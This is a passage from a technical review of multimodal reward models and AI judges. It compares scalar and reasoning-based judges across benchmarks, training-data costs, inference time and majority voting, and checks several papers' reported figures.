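BaseReward beats R1-Reward by 10 points or more on two of the test sets and loses by 9 on the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute that loss to a lack of coding data. Coding is BaseReward's weakest task, at 50.3%, but R1-Reward also leads by 12 points on correctness, 9 on preference and 18 on safety. BaseReward's seven category scores average 71.5%, not the reported 72.8%, which would put it slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 71.9%.

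The data are no longer equal here, because BaseReward trained on 14 times as many pairs as R1-Reward. Most of the extra gain on VL-RewardBench came from hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.7% with the 200,000 pairs to 92.2% with 2.8 million. Accuracy on general pairs rose from 79.1% to 81.8%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs barely improved, from 67.9% to 68.6%. (BaseReward's general and reasoning scores are swapped here from the published results, because only then does the overall accuracy of 82.16% come out exactly.)

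Zhang and colleagues also used both reward models to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a test that matters more in practice than a benchmark score. They trained it by GRPO on questions about perception, charts and reasoning, and changed only the reward. One version gave 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise. The hybrid also gave 1 for an exact match, but gave every other answer BaseReward's score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

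| Reward used in training | WildVision (conversation), win rate | LLaVA-Wild (conversation), score | V* (visual detail) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 48.4 | 82.3 | 74.9 | 61.8 |
| Rule only | 46.4 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| BaseReward and rule | 54.0 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 64.3 |

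Training with BaseReward gave better results than training with R1-Reward on seven of nine measures. The paper says BaseReward was better on all nine, but R1-Reward was ahead by 0.1 points on MMBench, a general test, and by 0.3 on MathVista. Most of the differences are about a point or less, and the researchers trained with each reward model only once. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that a judge should reason first, because R1-Reward's traces gave the trained model no visible advantage, even in mathematics, where training with either reward model made it slightly worse.

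### Switching the reasoning off

Another way to measure the value of a trace is to compare one model with its reasoning on and off. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this as part of a benchmark that asks judges to apply one named criterion at a time. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Responses that reason towards a known answer have a separate set of criteria, such as logic and conciseness.

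In the chart example, Response 1 would win on factual accuracy, while Response 2 might win on clarity. A judge that prefers Response 1 overall and repeats that choice for every criterion would then get clarity wrong. The benchmark has 425 prompts with 1,425 judgments on individual criteria, and on 315 of the prompts human annotators favour different responses for different criteria. The reasoning questions include only pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so a judge can't succeed just by solving the problem.

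The table shows the average accuracy on single criteria, in percent, without and with a reasoning phase.

| Model | Open-ended, without | Open-ended, with | Reasoning, without | Reasoning, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

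Both small models improved on both kinds of question, especially the reasoning questions. The large models changed by less than 3 points in either direction, which is within sampling error for sets of 1,000 and 425 judgments. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned what the small ones need to write out. They also conclude that reasoning helps more when the responses being judged contain reasoning, but InternVL3.5-38B lost 1.6 points on the reasoning questions and only 0.3 on the open-ended ones.

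Only the InternVL3.5 rows compare the same model with and without written text. The two Qwen3-VL versions at each size had different training, which may account for part of the 14-point gain at 8 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-8B's gains of 2 and 4 points are a safer guide to how much the text helps.

The standard prompt instructs every judge to justify its choice before stating it, so neither setting tests a bare verdict. The test compares a short justification with a long reasoning phase followed by a justification. Bare verdicts might do worse than the results in the "without" columns, so the full benefit of writing before the verdict could be larger than the table suggests.

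Reasoning made a bigger difference to whether the small judges followed the criterion at all. When the human labels for two criteria disagreed, InternVL3.5-8B got both right 25.0% of the time on open-ended questions without reasoning, the rate expected by chance, and 32.3% with reasoning. On reasoning questions, the figure rose from 28.8% to 39.2%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored below chance, at 18.4% on open-ended questions and 19.2% on reasoning questions, because it tended to pick the same winner for every criterion. Its reasoning version reached 37.3% and 51.3%.

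Training a judge to reason about overall preferences doesn't produce the same benefit. On the open-ended criteria, R1-Reward averaged 55.8% and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 54.4%. On the reasoning criteria, they averaged 54.5% and 55.3%. R1-Reward improved by 9 and 11 points on criteria about visual detail but got worse elsewhere. Its training rewarded one overall choice per pair, so the reward didn't depend on separating the criteria.

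Writing more can even make a judge worse at separating the criteria. Xiong and colleagues also had four proprietary models assess every criterion in one long output instead of in separate runs. GPT-4o's success on conflicting open-ended criteria fell from 44.9% to 26.4%, apparently because its early judgments biased later ones in the same direction. o4-mini fell from 43.1% to 40.1%, but GPT-5 rose from 38.5% to 43.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.9% to 41.1%. On reasoning questions, only GPT-5 improved. Judges such as UnifiedReward-Think, which score several dimensions within one trace, may therefore produce scores that are less independent than they look.

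### Judging answers about video

VideoRewardBench covers 28 judges, more than any of these studies. Zhang and colleagues tested them on pairs of answers to questions about video, covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. To make the questions hard, they dropped those that a strong model could answer without the video and those that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. Several of the judges share a starting model, so their designs can be compared with the starting model held constant. Accuracy is in percent.

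| Judge | Output | Overall | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting from LLaVA-OneVision-7B** | | | | |
| The starting model itself | Short explanation, then verdict | 55.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Verdict, then reasons | 57.1 | 42.1 | 77.5 |
| UnifiedReward | Verdict without a long trace | 56.6 | 45.3 | 71.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Trace, then verdict | 54.4 | 52.9 | 55.6 |
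| MM-RLHF-Reward | Critique, then score | 51.2 | 52.2 | 65.2 |
| **Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | | | | |
| The starting model itself | Short explanation, then verdict | 54.6 | 46.8 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Score only | 60.5 | 54.0 | 80.1 |
| R1-Reward | Trace, then verdict | 39.0 | 30.6 | 47.9 |

In both groups, the judges that write first score lower overall than the specialised judges that don't. The most closely related pair is UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think, which was developed from it. Learning to write traces raised accuracy by 7.6 points on reasoning questions and 5.1 on short perception questions, but lowered it by 7.4 points on long descriptions and 15.6 on safety. With safety excluded, UnifiedReward-Think would score almost 2 points higher than UnifiedReward.

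The safety loss may come from the judge's usual dimensions, which are semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity. The better response in a safety pair is often a refusal, such as a one-line apology for not explaining how to build a device shown in the video. A refusal doesn't describe or answer anything, so it will tend to lose on all three.

R1-Reward's 39.0% is harder to interpret because it is well below chance. Either R1-Reward systematically prefers the worse answer or many of its outputs contain no usable verdict. The second explanation looks more likely. The scoring counts a tie or an unreadable output as a failure, and R1-Reward's accuracy rose by 14.3% when the researchers took a majority vote over nine outputs instead of using one. If it usually preferred the worse answer, voting would tend to lower its accuracy. R1-Reward had also never trained on video. The result shows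 that the judge is fragile outside its training conditions, but it is poor evidence about how useful its reasoning is.

Zhang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better transfer from images to video. Flex-Judge's result supports this. The model learned to reason about text-only pairs, and on video it scored 34.6%, 20 points below its starting model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the test, 63.6% (the paper's abstract lists GPT-4o as the best, but it scored 57.0%). LLaVA-Critic-72B, which states its preference before its reasons, nearly matched Gemini at 63.0%.

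### Reading an image and reasoning about it

Research on question-answering models may explain these mixed results. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 general-purpose multimodal models on 12 kinds of task.

| Task | Average change from writing steps first |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Reasoning across several images | +4.9 |
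| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating objects in an image | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Writing before the verdict helped when the task required combining facts and hurt when it relied mainly on perception. In the chart example, a written trace can help the model subtract 55 from 70, which is reasoning, but it won't make the Q2 bar easier to read as 55, which is perception.

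Jin and colleagues broke mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, some about the image and some about text or numbers alone, to find out which kind causes models more trouble. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, and accuracy on those questions better predicted success on the full problem. In logic problems, over 80% of the errors they examined came from faulty reasoning about what the image shows.

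These models were answering questions, and the pattern only partly holds for judges. In the BaseReward study, R1-Reward beat the scalar model by 4.6 points on mathematics, as expected. But it also won by 7.3 points on hallucination, which depends mostly on perception, and lost by 3.8 points on the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench. One difference is that a judge can check the claims the responses already make about the image, as MJ1 does.

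The effect of model size also differs. On logic and algorithm problems, Jin and colleagues found that large models did better when they wrote out their steps, while small ones often did worse. In Multi-Crit, the small judges improved and the large ones hardly changed. Perhaps small models need to write out their reasoning to apply a stated criterion and large ones don't, whereas a hard logic problem is beyond a small model either way.

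### Where the designs stand on the benchmarks

No design scores highest on every benchmark. The next table compares scalar models with reasoning judges of the same size, 7 billion parameters, by overall accuracy or its nearest equivalent.

| Test set | Scalar model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 82.2 (BaseReward) | 75.9 (UnifiedReward-Think on Qwen2.5-VL) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | 91.8 (BaseReward) | 82.9 (Proxy-GRM) |
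| VideoRewardBench | 60.5 (Skywork-VL-Reward) | 54.4 (UnifiedReward-Think) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.8 (BaseReward) | 85.6 (Proxy-GRM) |

The scalar models' leads are due in large part to more training data. BaseReward was trained on 2.8 million pairs and Proxy-GRM, the reasoning judge, on about 50,000, so Proxy-GRM gained much more performance per pair. On Multimodal RewardBench, BaseReward still scores lower despite the extra data.

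On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the hardest of the image test sets, the two top-scoring models, MJ1 (77.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro, can both reason at length. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 1 to 4 points on each of the three tasks that involve generated images. The three general-purpose models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. It is also impossible to tell from the ranking how much the reasoning contributes, because the models differ in size and training as well as in what they write.

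## What the training data costs

BaseReward trained on 2.8 million preference pairs and Proxy-GRM on about 50,000, but these counts leave out much of the cost. A scalar reward model needs only labels, while a judge that writes critiques or reasoning usually also needs examples of them, written by people or a stronger model.

### Reasons written by people

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues began with more than 10 million samples and cut them to 29,997 questions. They grouped the images by visual similarity and drew from each of 100 groups to give annotators a wide range of material. Annotation took two months. More than 50 annotators did the work, and eight researchers checked it and sent poor annotations back. Questions with long answers took over 8 minutes each on average.

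These figures allow a rough estimate of the labour. The dataset has 9,575 image questions with long answers and 4,235 questions about video. If each of those took 8 minutes and each of the other 16,187 questions took 4, one pass through the dataset would take about 2,900 hours. Fifty people working full time for two months, at 340 hours each, would supply 17,000 hours. Part-time work, training and repeated annotation could all explain the difference. The true total is probably between these two figures, or 1.5 to 8.5 minutes for each of the 120,000 pairs. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, the annotators' time would have cost between $29,000 and $170,000.

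The written reasons account for only part of this, because the annotators would have had to study the image and compare the answers even if the researchers had wanted only labels. But the notes were too short to help much until GPT-4o expanded them, so the researchers still needed a stronger model as well as human writing.

### Traces written by a stronger model

For R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the traces for all of their roughly 200,000 pairs, with up to three attempts per pair. If GPT-4o reads 2,000 tokens and writes 400 per attempt, at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, one attempt at every pair would cost $1,800, and three would cost $5,400. This is far less than the estimate for MM-RLHF, but about half of R1-Reward's labels come from MM-RLHF, so R1-Reward also depends on those months of human work.

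UnifiedReward-Think used about 5,000 traces from GPT-4o, one fortieth as many, but its training drew on about 105,000 labelled pairs in total: 42,700 for generated images, 15,700 for generated videos and 47,000 for answers about images or videos. It also started from a model that could already judge, whereas R1-Reward had to learn both the task and the format.

Both projects checked GPT-4o's traces by their verdicts, so any flawed trace that reached the right answer passed. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, GPT-4o judges 60 correctly by sound reasoning and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will match the label, so 80 traces pass and a quarter of them are unsound. With up to three independent attempts per pair, about 35 of the 40 guessed pairs would produce a match, raising the unsound share to 37%. R1-Reward's retries probably did less damage, because GPT-4o ran at a setting where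 it gives mostly the same response each time.

When the label is wrong, the filter throws out a trace that correctly prefers the better response and keeps one that argues for the worse response. A person could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of accepted traces, at a small fraction of the cost of annotating the whole set.

### Planted errors and borrowed reasoning

A developer can also avoid collecting preference labels. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) began with about 100,000 existing questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and geometry, each with a reference answer. They treated the reference as the best response and had a multimodal model write four worse versions. They prompted it to choose an error that suited the question, such as a misreading of the image, a missing part, a faulty calculation or a false fact. For a question about a chart, "15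 more than Q2" might become "10 more than Q2".

When developers have a model insert an error into a reference answer, they know which response is better. The reference answer doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the altered version is worse. But the altered answers may share some habit of the model that wrote them, and a judge could then learn to recognise edited text instead of checking the image.

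The reasoning traces come from a text-only model, because Pi and colleagues found that multimodal models couldn't yet write reliable long reasoning. They produced each trace in three steps:

1. A multimodal model describes the image in detail.
2. A text model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, reads the description, the question and the candidate answers. It also gets a hint about which answer is right, in case the description lacks the necessary detail. It then writes a comparison as if it had judged the answers independently.
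3. Another language model deletes any mention of the hint and changes "image description" to "image".

When the prompt includes the hint, a correct verdict is almost no evidence that the trace is good. If the description of the chart omits the height of the Q2 bar, the text model can still calculate 55 from Response 1, which gives a rise of 15 to a final value of 70. After the clean-up, the trace may read "the image shows Q2 at 55", although the text model never saw the image. A judge trained on this example would learn to present a figure taken from a response as one it had seen in the image.

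The second stage of training uses GRPO on questions with two to four candidate answers. The verdict counts for 90% of the reward and the format for 10%. At first, training made the outputs steadily longer, until some repeated themselves or never finished. Pi and colleagues fixed this by giving zero reward to any output over a maximum length, and a limit of 1,024 worked best.

The MR-Judge paper's introduction describes MR-Judge-8K, a dataset of about 3,000 traces for supervised training and 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning. Its experiments section gives 31,703 traces and 52,080 questions, about ten times as many, so the "8K" in the name may be a mistake for "80K".

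The ablation compares the two stages, and the table gives overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench in percent. Pi and colleagues point out that an outdated scoring script mixed up some general and hallucination pairs in other published results, so macro accuracy would be less reliable here.

| Version | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-VL) | 30.9 | 47.5 |
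| Supervised training on borrowed traces | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Both | 72.2 | 75.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone, which used no traces from another model, produced most of the improvement. Adding traces gained another 2.0 points for the smaller judge and 2.8 for the larger one. Those gains may overstate the traces' value, because the version with both stages also trained on more questions. For a developer with a small budget, planting errors in existing answers therefore looks like a better first investment than buying traces.

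This result is hard to reconcile with R1-Reward, which found that reinforcement learning worked poorly without a cold start. Planted errors may give cleaner labels than human or AI preferences, which would make the reward less noisy. The two projects also used different training algorithms, which could explain the difference. Swapping the datasets could distinguish between these explanations.

MR. Judge's final score is 3.6 points higher than R1-Reward's, and both started from the same model. No human preference labels were collected for MR. Judge. Its training data was built from questions and answers that people had already written for another purpose.

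### Pairs found by tree search

Planted errors make the wrong answer look much like the right one. Real answers also differ in length and style, which a judge can learn to use as a shortcut. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling answer length as well as correctness.

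The method, Judge-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for exploring many possible sequences of steps. The tree starts from an image and a question with a known answer, and each branch adds one step of reasoning. For the chart, one branch might read the Q2 bar as 55 and another as 60. The search completes these partial solutions, estimates how likely each branch is to end in the right answer, and uses the estimates to decide which branch to extend next. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes the solutions, and a stronger model, Seed1.6-VL, guides the selection.

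Chen and colleagues keep both correct and wrong solutions and sort each kind into short and long. They then pair correct solutions with wrong ones in all four combinations of length. The correct solution is shorter in some pairs and longer in others, so a judge can't succeed by always picking the shorter or the longer one.

They added 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 from public datasets. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent. The last two columns come from M-JudgeBench, their own benchmark of 3,712 pairs. The length column covers pairs whose answers differ greatly in length.

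| Training | VL-RewardBench | Length pairs | M-JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 24.7 | 50.8 |
| Public pairs, supervised | 77.2 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Public and tree-search pairs, supervised | 76.8 | 34.2 | 57.5 |
| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture | 80.8 | 44.5 | 62.4 |

With only 9% more data, supervised training gained 8 points on the length pairs and lost almost nothing on VL-RewardBench. The public pairs had given the model a new bias toward short solutions. Before training, it chose a correct short solution over a wrong long one 65% of the time, and a correct long solution over a wrong short one 52% of the time. After training on the public pairs, these figures were 90% and 27%. The tree-search pairs partly reversed this change, bringing the figures to 84% and 41%.

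Length still misled the judge badly when the right response was a bare answer and the wrong one came with a full explanation. Even after reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter judge got only 36% of these pairs right, up from 3% before any training. These pairs also contain the hardest questions in the benchmark, because Chen and colleagues used this format only when none of their answering models could produce correct reasoning.

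The reinforcement learning stage used the 13,000 tree-search pairs and 16,000 public ones. There was no run on public pairs alone, so the stage's gains could come from the training method, the new data or both.

The reasoning from the tree search becomes part of the answers, and the resulting M-Judger models output only a verdict when tested. The extra computation therefore produces harder training pairs, which any reward model design could use, including a scalar one.

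Chen and colleagues also removed training questions that appear in VL-RewardBench, including samples from RLAIF-V and POVID. R1-Reward's training data draws on both datasets. Unless its developers removed the shared samples too, some of its high score on hallucination pairs may come from questions it was trained on.

### Learning to judge from text

*MSRL*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, starts from plentiful text-only preference pairs and brings images in gradually.

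In the first stage, the model learns the output format from a public text dataset with written rationales. It then trains with GRPO on 400,000 text pairs from a public set of about a million. The part of the model that processes images stays frozen because the training data is all text.

The second stage uses 19,442 multimodal pairs with a caption in place of each image or video. The judge still reads only text, but its tasks are now the ones it will face later, such as deciding which of two captioned images fits a prompt better. It gets an extra 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task. The researchers mix in pairs from the first stage so that the model doesn't forget what it learned there.

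A distillation step then connects the captions to the images. The caption-trained judge writes several traces for each pair, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The researchers keep the trace the judge is most confident in, among those that agree with the majority and have the right format. The model then receives the actual image and learns to write both the caption and that trace. This step needs no human labels, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the traces share. If the caption of the sales chart omits the Q2 bar, the judge has to guess the bar's height in every trace.

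The third stage is reinforcement learning on 20,038 multimodal pairs. Of these, 8,000 concern answers about images, 5,139 generated images, 2,343 answers about video and 4,556 generated videos.

The method uses more than the 20,000 multimodal labels, because the caption pairs also come from labelled multimodal data. Both stages draw on the same six datasets, so the total is between about 22,500 and 39,500 pairs, depending on how much the two stages' pairs overlap. That is still well below R1-Reward's 200,000.

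Macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 66.6% to 75.9%. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench. These gains come from the whole sequence, including the caption and distillation steps, so they can't be attributed to text training alone. The strongest sign that the text stage matters is that larger models gained more from it, across sizes from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

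The evidence for mixing old text pairs into the caption stage is weaker. On a version of VL-RewardBench with captions in place of images, accuracy was 74.6% with no text pairs and 75.5% with one text pair for every four caption pairs. *MSRL* describes leaving out the text as a clear degradation, but differences this small could be chance, and two of the other mixtures scored lower than the version with no text, at 73.8% and 74.2%.

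### What a pair count leaves out

R1-Reward was trained on 200,000 pairs and beat IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model trained on more than a million examples, so its developers call it highly data-efficient. But those pairs came with traces written by GPT-4o. A label marking which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, so 200,000 labels would fit in 25 kilobytes. At 400 tokens each, the traces add 80 million tokens about what to look for and how to compare answers. R1-Reward's count also excludes the training data from which GPT-4o learned to write them.

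A fairer count of the training data would include the teacher model, though the teacher doesn't always contribute much. UnifiedReward-Think did almost as well with a weaker teacher, and MR. Judge did well without one. A developer can't tell from the number of pairs how much the teacher contributed. The labels also took different amounts of work. An MM-RLHF pair took minutes of a person's time, while an MR. Judge pair took a call to a model.

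R1-Reward's computing cost was small compared with the cost of human annotation. Its cold start took about 8 hours and its reinforcement learning 12 hours on four H800 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is $240, less than the estimated price of GPT-4o's traces. UnifiedReward-Think used eight H100 GPUs for its supervised stages and 64 H20 GPUs for GRPO. It kept the cost of GRPO down by using only the pairs the model had misjudged.

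The table sets the labels beside the written examples that came with them. Its hardware column covers the two projects just described.

| Model | Labels | Written examples for training | Source of the writing | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward (scalar) | More than 1 million examples | None | – | – |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 120,000 human-ranked pairs | Critiques of the responses | Annotators, expanded by GPT-4o | – |
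| R1-Reward | 200,000 pairs, about half from MM-RLHF | Traces for the same pairs | GPT-4o | 4 H800s for 20 hours |
| UnifiedReward-Think | About 105,000 pairs, after earlier judge training | About 5,000 traces, then its own | GPT-4o, then the model itself | 8 H100s, then 64 H20s |
| MR. Judge | About 84,000 questions with planted errors | 31,703 traces | A text model given captions and hints | – |
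| M-Judger | 142,000 public and 13,000 tree-search pairs | None | – | – |
| MSRL | 400,000 text pairs and 22,500 to 39,500 multimodal pairs | Text rationales, then its own traces | A public dataset, then the model itself | – |

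## What a written judgment costs at inference time

A developer pays for training data once but for inference every time the judge runs. A judge that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning may run hundreds of thousands of times, so even an extra second per judgment adds up.

### One pass or several hundred

A scalar reward model produces its score in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers that can process thousands of input tokens. A reasoning judge produces only the first token of its trace in that pass. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a 400-token trace takes about 400 sequential passes.

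Each of those passes handles a single token but still reads all the model's weights from memory. Seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 chip reads about 4 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 3.5 milliseconds per token and 1.4 seconds for the whole trace.

The arithmetic in those passes is small by comparison. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, give a figure of 13.1 billion operations per token for a model this size. At that rate, a 2,600-token prompt takes about 34 trillion operations, and a 400-token trace adds only about 5 trillion. Comparisons based on operation counts therefore greatly understate the waiting time that written text adds. Batching reduces cost because a chip writing traces for many pairs at once reads the weights once for all of them, but no single trace finishes sooner.

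The measured difference in time between judging with and without written reasoning varies greatly. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a text-only judge with 8 billion parameters on one pair of responses at a time. The judge took 0.12 seconds when it named the better response with its first token and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long.

For multimodal models, *Learning What Matters* reports that a reasoning judge took only 2.4 times as much GPU time as a scalar model. On one H20 GPU, judging all of VL-RewardBench took 0.216 GPU-hours with the scalar model Skywork-VL-Reward and 0.518 with the reasoning judge UnifiedReward-Think. If each run covered the 1,250 pairs once, the scalar model took 0.62 seconds per pair (0.31 per response) and the reasoning judge took 1.5.

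The scalar model has to process the image twice, once with each response, which explains part of the difference. The traces must also have been short or batched, because 1.5 seconds is barely enough for one 400-token trace. The same timings list the MM-RLHF reward model at 0.218 GPU-hours, about the same as the scalar models. A model that writes two critiques per pair can't be that fast, so the figure probably leaves out the critiques.

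### Ranking eight responses

The number of judgments matters as much as the time each one takes. To rank eight responses, a scalar model runs eight times and a critique-then-score model writes eight critiques. A reasoning judge that compares every pair writes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 traces, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders to control for position bias. A knockout tournament needs only seven traces.

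The table shows these counts multiplied by the two sets of timings, with judgments running one after another. For text, a scalar pass is assumed to take as long as a first-token verdict.

| Method | Judgments | Multimodal model | Text model, unbatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 2.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Reasoning judge, knockout | 7 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Reasoning judge, every pair | 28 | 42 seconds | 13 minutes |
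| Reasoning judge, every pair in both orders | 56 | 84 seconds | 25 minutes |

A knockout needs few comparisons, but a single wrong judgment can eliminate the best response. That response has to win three rounds, so if the judge gets each of its matches right 80% of the time, it wins the tournament only 51% of the time. A knockout also doesn't rank the other responses, so GRPO, which needs a reward for every sampled output, can't use it directly.

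At these speeds, scoring eight answers to each of 50,000 training questions would take a scalar model about 35 GPU-hours. Comparing every pair of answers to each question once would take UnifiedReward-Think about 580 GPU-hours, roughly seven times what R1-Reward's entire training took, though on different chips. Shorter traces reduce the time only proportionally, so the roughly 15% drop in R1-Reward's trace length during reinforcement learning would save at most about 15% of the time.

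Another shortcut is to show the judge all the responses at once and ask for the best. Yang and colleagues tried this with sets of four, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of R1-Reward, which was trained only on pairs, fell on images from 58.8% with all six pairwise comparisons to 40.0% with one direct choice. GPT-5 did about equally well either way, at 87.1% and 87.5%. So the shortcut can work, but it may not work for a judge trained only on pairs.

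### Asking the same judge fifteen times

Some developers use more compute at inference by sampling several traces for the same pair and taking the majority verdict. Zhang and colleagues did this with R1-Reward, using 15 traces per pair.

| Test set and measure | One trace | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.92 | 76.46 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | 80.59 | 86.47 |

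On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, voting raised the number of correctly judged pairs by ten out of 170, and five votes were enough for a gain of eight. Voting added 8.9 points on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 6.2 on coding, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. The single traces came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and the votes came from random sampling, so some of each change may come from the switch in decoding method.

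Voting helps only on pairs where the judge is already right more than half the time. Suppose each trace independently reaches the right verdict with probability p. With 15 votes, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(15, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed from k = 8 to 15,

where C(15, k) counts the ways to choose k traces out of 15. The table gives the results in percent.

| One trace right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 15 right | At least one of 15 right |
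|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.4 | 96 |
| 40 | 32 | 21 | 99.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 99.997 |
| 60 | 68 | 79 | More than 99.99 |
| 80 | 94 | 99.6 | More than 99.99 |

Voting makes a judge more consistent, even on pairs it usually gets wrong. Taking 15 votes would raise R1-Reward's accuracy to 95% if it had a 70% chance of being right on every pair, but would change nothing if it were always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the others. The actual gain on VL-RewardBench was 4.5 points, which is much closer to the second case, so most of R1-Reward's errors there seem to be ones it tends to repeat.

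Position bias is one such repeated error. If the judge favours the first response on a close pair, taking 15 votes in the same order will strengthen the bias. Splitting the votes between the two orders needs no extra votes and would cancel some of the bias.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 15 verdicts was right. The figure approached 100%, and they conclude that R1-Reward has the potential to classify every sample correctly. But there are only two possible verdicts, so 15 coin flips would include the right one 99.997% of the time. Even a judge that is wrong on a pair four times out of five would give at least one right verdict in 15 tries 96% of the time. The result shows that R1-Reward rarely gets a pair wrong all 15 times, but not that it can identify which of its verdicts is right.

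For the MM-RLHF reward model, averaging the scores from several critiques lowered accuracy, because one bad critique can outweigh several good ones. For example, five critiques of Response 1 might lead to scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and −2.6, where the last critique misread the chart, while Response 2 gets 0.1 every time. Response 1 scores higher four times out of five but has a lower average, −0.04 against 0.1. It would still win if the medians were compared. MM-RLHF reports no test of the median or of voting, so the drop in accuracy may come more from averaging than from using several critiques.

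### Scoring without writing

The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* writes no critique or reasoning and scores all the responses in a single pass. Yang and colleagues place the prompt and all the responses in one sequence, with a special separator token between responses. A small reward head then computes each response's score from the model's internal representation at that response's last token.

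Training raises the best response's score relative to all the others:

loss = −log(exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i)).

If the best of four responses scores 2.0 and the others score 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the fraction is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. With two responses, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

The model reads the responses in order, so each response's score can depend on earlier responses but not on later ones. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to discourage position bias.

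The speed-up comes from reading the image or video only once. With V tokens for the shared prompt and image and T for each of N responses, separate scoring reads N(V + T) tokens and joint scoring reads V + NT. For a hypothetical video of 12,000 tokens and four responses of 100 tokens each, the ratio is 3.9. For a hypothetical image of 1,000 tokens and four responses of 400 tokens each, it is 2.2. The researchers measured similar speed-ups with four responses, up to 3.9 times on video and about 2 times on images. With two responses, the speed-up was about 1.9 times. All these figures compare the model with a scalar model that scores one response at a time, so the advantage over a reasoning judge should be larger.

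The researchers trained two 4-billion-parameter versions, one from Molmo2 and one from Qwen3-VL, on 436,000 preference samples. They also built two new test sets, MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video, in which the model must pick the best of four responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, with macro accuracy for VL-RewardBench and VideoRewardBench.

| Test set | Joint scoring, Molmo2 | Joint scoring, Qwen3-VL | R1-Reward | GPT-5 |
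|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 82.2 | 63.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 64.6 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 92.4 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 62.5 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 87.1 |
| VideoRewardBench | 66.3 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 50.7 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 69.5 |

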